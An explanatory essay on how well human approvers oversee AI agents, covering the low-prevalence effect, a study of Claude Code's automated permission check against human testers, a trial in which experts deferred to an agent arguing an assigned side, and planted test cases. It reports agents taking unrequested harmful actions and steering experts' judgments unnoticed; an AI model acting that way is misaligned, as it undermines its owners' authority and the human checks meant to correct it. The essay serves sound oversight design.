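Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Other researchers have since found the same effect in searches for driving hazards, skin lesions and letters on a screen, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

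Experts can also miss more problems when problems are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the scans showed cancer. According to a summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work but 12% in the special session. Because the scans were the same, their difficulty can't explain the gap.

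An approver may also catch common problems reliably but often miss the rarest ones. Players of a game about finding illegal items spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Suppose approvers at the freight company should refuse two of the 240 requests they get each day, or 0.8%. The exact miss rates from searching images may not apply to reading contracts. But if the effect does, approvers will miss a larger share of bad requests as the agents improve. Halving the agents' error rate would leave one bad request a day, and the approvers would have even less reason to expect it.

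*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that made people wait before answering or showed them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Neither method removed the low-prevalence effect. An approval screen that disables its button for ten seconds might therefore annoy people without making them more careful.

### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

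Anthropic compared the automated check in Claude Code with human approval before making the check the default in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

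The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them blocked, and the rest of this table is calculated from these figures.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Having a person review everything the check allowed would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, an improvement of about half a percentage point.

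Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. The testers may have done worse later because they were tired or because, after 50 harmless prompts, they had good reason to expect another, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The study has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose customer database was at risk might read more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study measures the group's performance rather than any one person's reliability. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, using the sort of commands the product is meant to block. An unwise clause in a contract might be harder for both people and software to spot than such a command. Still, the gap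 is so large that these limits probably don't reverse the result for routine coding commands.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence because users chose which mode to work in, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. An AI model graded the harm.

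In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they object much more often when the decision is larger. The rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, because a user may reject a safe plan that would build the wrong feature. But a person who rejects a plan has at least formed an opinion about it, which is less certain for someone who approves a prompt.

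People can also respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. A company that asks for approval too often may therefore lose the approval step altogether, unless it prevents users from changing the setting.

### Deferring to the agent

People can give an agent their full attention and still let it decide. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 professionals with experience in estimating cause and effect from data to use Claude Code to evaluate a programme that advises farms. The participants then recommended whether an imaginary farming cooperative should expand or end the programme.

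Along the way, each participant had to make four choices, each with two defensible answers. One was whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating cost (Turner 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour, and the participant didn't know this. The agent then made an honest case for that answer.

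Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They would reach that rate if they followed the agent on 72% of decisions and ignored it on the other 28%, agreeing with it by chance on half of those.

The coin flip had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the recommendation depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the sides assigned for those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An approver who insists on making the final decision may therefore have less control than it seems if an agent has framed every earlier step.

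Participants often didn't notice or didn't mention this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

In 77% of the decisions studied in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants already had a view and the agent disagreed, they switched to the agent's view 60% of the time.

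The trial covered one task with invented data, in a field that was new to the participants, and nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 people had started. The agent also had instructions to take sides. Ordinary agents don't, but they still have preferences. Without an assigned side, the agent in the trial picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If all the freight company's approvers consult copies of one agent, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

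Deferring to the agent can be sensible, since both answers in the trial were reasonable and the agent may know more than the person. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. So the agent seems to have improved the work while taking over many of the decisions. That is a good result if approval is meant to catch mistakes, but not if it is meant to keep authority with the owners.

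Expertise only partly protects against approval without scrutiny. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) observed 20 professionals doing the same data-science test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, even though they then finished less of the test. But The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that among 50 professional readers of breast scans, the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

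### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

An organization can also make careful review impossible. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes how the American health insurer used software to check some claims against a list of the diagnoses for which it would cover each treatment. When the diagnosis wasn't on the list, a doctor signed the refusal, often in a large batch. Over two months in 2022, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

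At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Spending six minutes on each would take 30,000 hours, enough to occupy nearly 90 doctors full time for the two months. The speed alone shows that the doctors didn't read the patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine claims, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the patients have already been treated. The second point is true, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

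The company could better defend signing in batches by saying that the doctors had approved the list of diagnoses and each refusal merely applied it. Approving a policy like this can be a sensible use of a doctor's time. But the company should then say that the doctors approved a policy, because a signature on each refusal suggests that a doctor considered that patient. Someone should also check how the policy treats unusual patients. California's requirement that a clinician decide such refusals would achieve little if the clinician spent only 1.2 seconds on each.

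### What an approval rate can't show

Because users approve 97% of prompts, Anthropic suspects that many click through them by reflex. That may be right, but a perfect approver would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were sound. For the same reason, it is hard to judge the Pentagon's approval of every high-casualty strike that air commanders proposed in Iraq in 2003.

Suppose two approvers at the freight company each receive 1,000 requests, of which they should refuse 20.

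| | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approver | 18 of 20 | 5 of 980 | 97.7% |
| Careless approver | 3 of 20 | 20 of 980 | 97.7% |

The company can't tell these approvers apart by their approval rates, although one catches six times as many bad requests as the other. A target for refusals would make matters worse, because the careless approver could meet it by refusing requests at random.

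IMDA recommends monitoring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ greatly from the others'. It treats a low rejection rate or a short response time as a possible warning sign.

Response times are most useful when they are very short. Someone who approves a 12-page contract in four seconds hasn't read it, but someone who takes ten minutes may have spent that time away from their desk. The company should compare times for similar requests, since an experienced approver can check a familiar supplier's invoice quickly and well.

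Comparing approvers works only if they get similar requests, so the software should assign ordinary requests at random. An approver who handles 960 requests a month and normally refuses about 3% would refuse about 29, and rarely fewer than 18 by chance. An approver who refuses only five requests deserves a closer look, though that person could be right and the others too strict. If all five approvers have stopped reading the requests, their refusal rates will be similar and the comparison won't reveal the problem.

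### Planting test cases

A company can measure whether approvers catch bad requests by planting some. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Many countries require a system that adds a fake image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real traveller's bag, as Becker and colleagues describe. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall too low must take extra training.

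The freight company could test its approvers by adding 12 fake requests a day, such as a forged change of bank details, to the 240 real ones, and making sure that approving a fake has no effect. At six minutes each, the tests would take 72 minutes of the approvers' time a day and raise their load from 0.80 to 0.84. After 20 working days, each approver would have seen about 48 tests. If an approver caught 40 of them, the company could estimate that person's catch rate at 83%, give or take about 11 percentage points.

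Tests may also help people pay attention, because they make problems less rare. At the freight company, they would raise the share of requests that approvers should refuse from 0.8% to 5.6%. In an experiment with 102 students searching for a letter T among Ls, Becker and colleagues found that adding known targets, with feedback, helped the students find more of the real ones, while false alarms stayed rare. But when the students had to look for two letters, detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared more often in the tests. If every fake request involves a forged bank account, approvers may get better at spotting forged accounts and still miss a contract that bars the company from serving a whole industry.

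The evidence for planted cases is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of an earlier set of seven remedies, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Planted cases are therefore a fairly safe way to measure approvers, but they are less certain to improve them.

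These tests also cannot detect deference on questions without a wrong answer. In the October trial, a participant who accepted the agent's choice every time had made no error that a test could catch. The company could measure deference as the researchers did, by having the agent argue for a randomly chosen side on decisions with two good options and recording how often the approver agrees. It would have to tell approvers that it sometimes does this, and use only decisions where the owners would accept either result.

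### Fewer questions or no questions

Organizations could respond to this evidence by asking people to approve fewer, more important decisions, or by replacing human approval with automated checks. The August study strongly supports automation when requests are frequent, small and easy to check, because if people miss 86% of dangerous commands, requiring them to approve every command mostly creates the appearance of safety.

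However, an automated check may miss the same kind of action every time, whereas a person's mistakes vary from day to day. An attacker who discovers the gap can keep using it. The check also can't consent on the owners' behalf to something they want to decide themselves, such as closing a depot.

Where people remain involved, it is better to send them the requests that an automated check blocks, a short list of decisions that always need approval, and only a small sample of what the check lets through. Suppose the check reviews 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad. If it catches 89% of the bad ones and wrongly stops 0.4% of the good ones, as in two separate tests by Anthropic, it blocks about 18 bad requests and four good ones. Most of the 22 requests a person then reviews are real problems. Only about two of the other 978 are bad, so few that a person reviewing them all would probably miss them.

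Asking for approval less often doesn't stop approvers from deferring to the agent. Closing a depot is important and rare enough for an approver to spend a day on it, but an agent will probably have chosen the forecasts, the alternatives and the order in which the approver sees them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume the expert still makes such choices. According to KIberblick, the researchers suggest that agents ask for the person's view first or give the best argument for each option. For the depot, the approver could see the raw figures and write down a preliminary answer before reading the agent's recommendation. This would be far too slow for 240 requests a day but easy for two or three a month.

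IMDA recommends keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear. It also suggests requiring written reasons for high-risk decisions and letting people edit a plan instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Tencent's CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, including any side effects. This helps users who can't read the command, but they then depend on the explanation being right.

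Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It has shown that people review commands badly, but reviewing a single major change is a different task from answering the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. The high rejection rate for plans gives some reason to think that people review major changes better. The August study didn't test this, however, so a company that follows the advice should plant a few flawed high-stakes changes and see whether its reviewers catch them.
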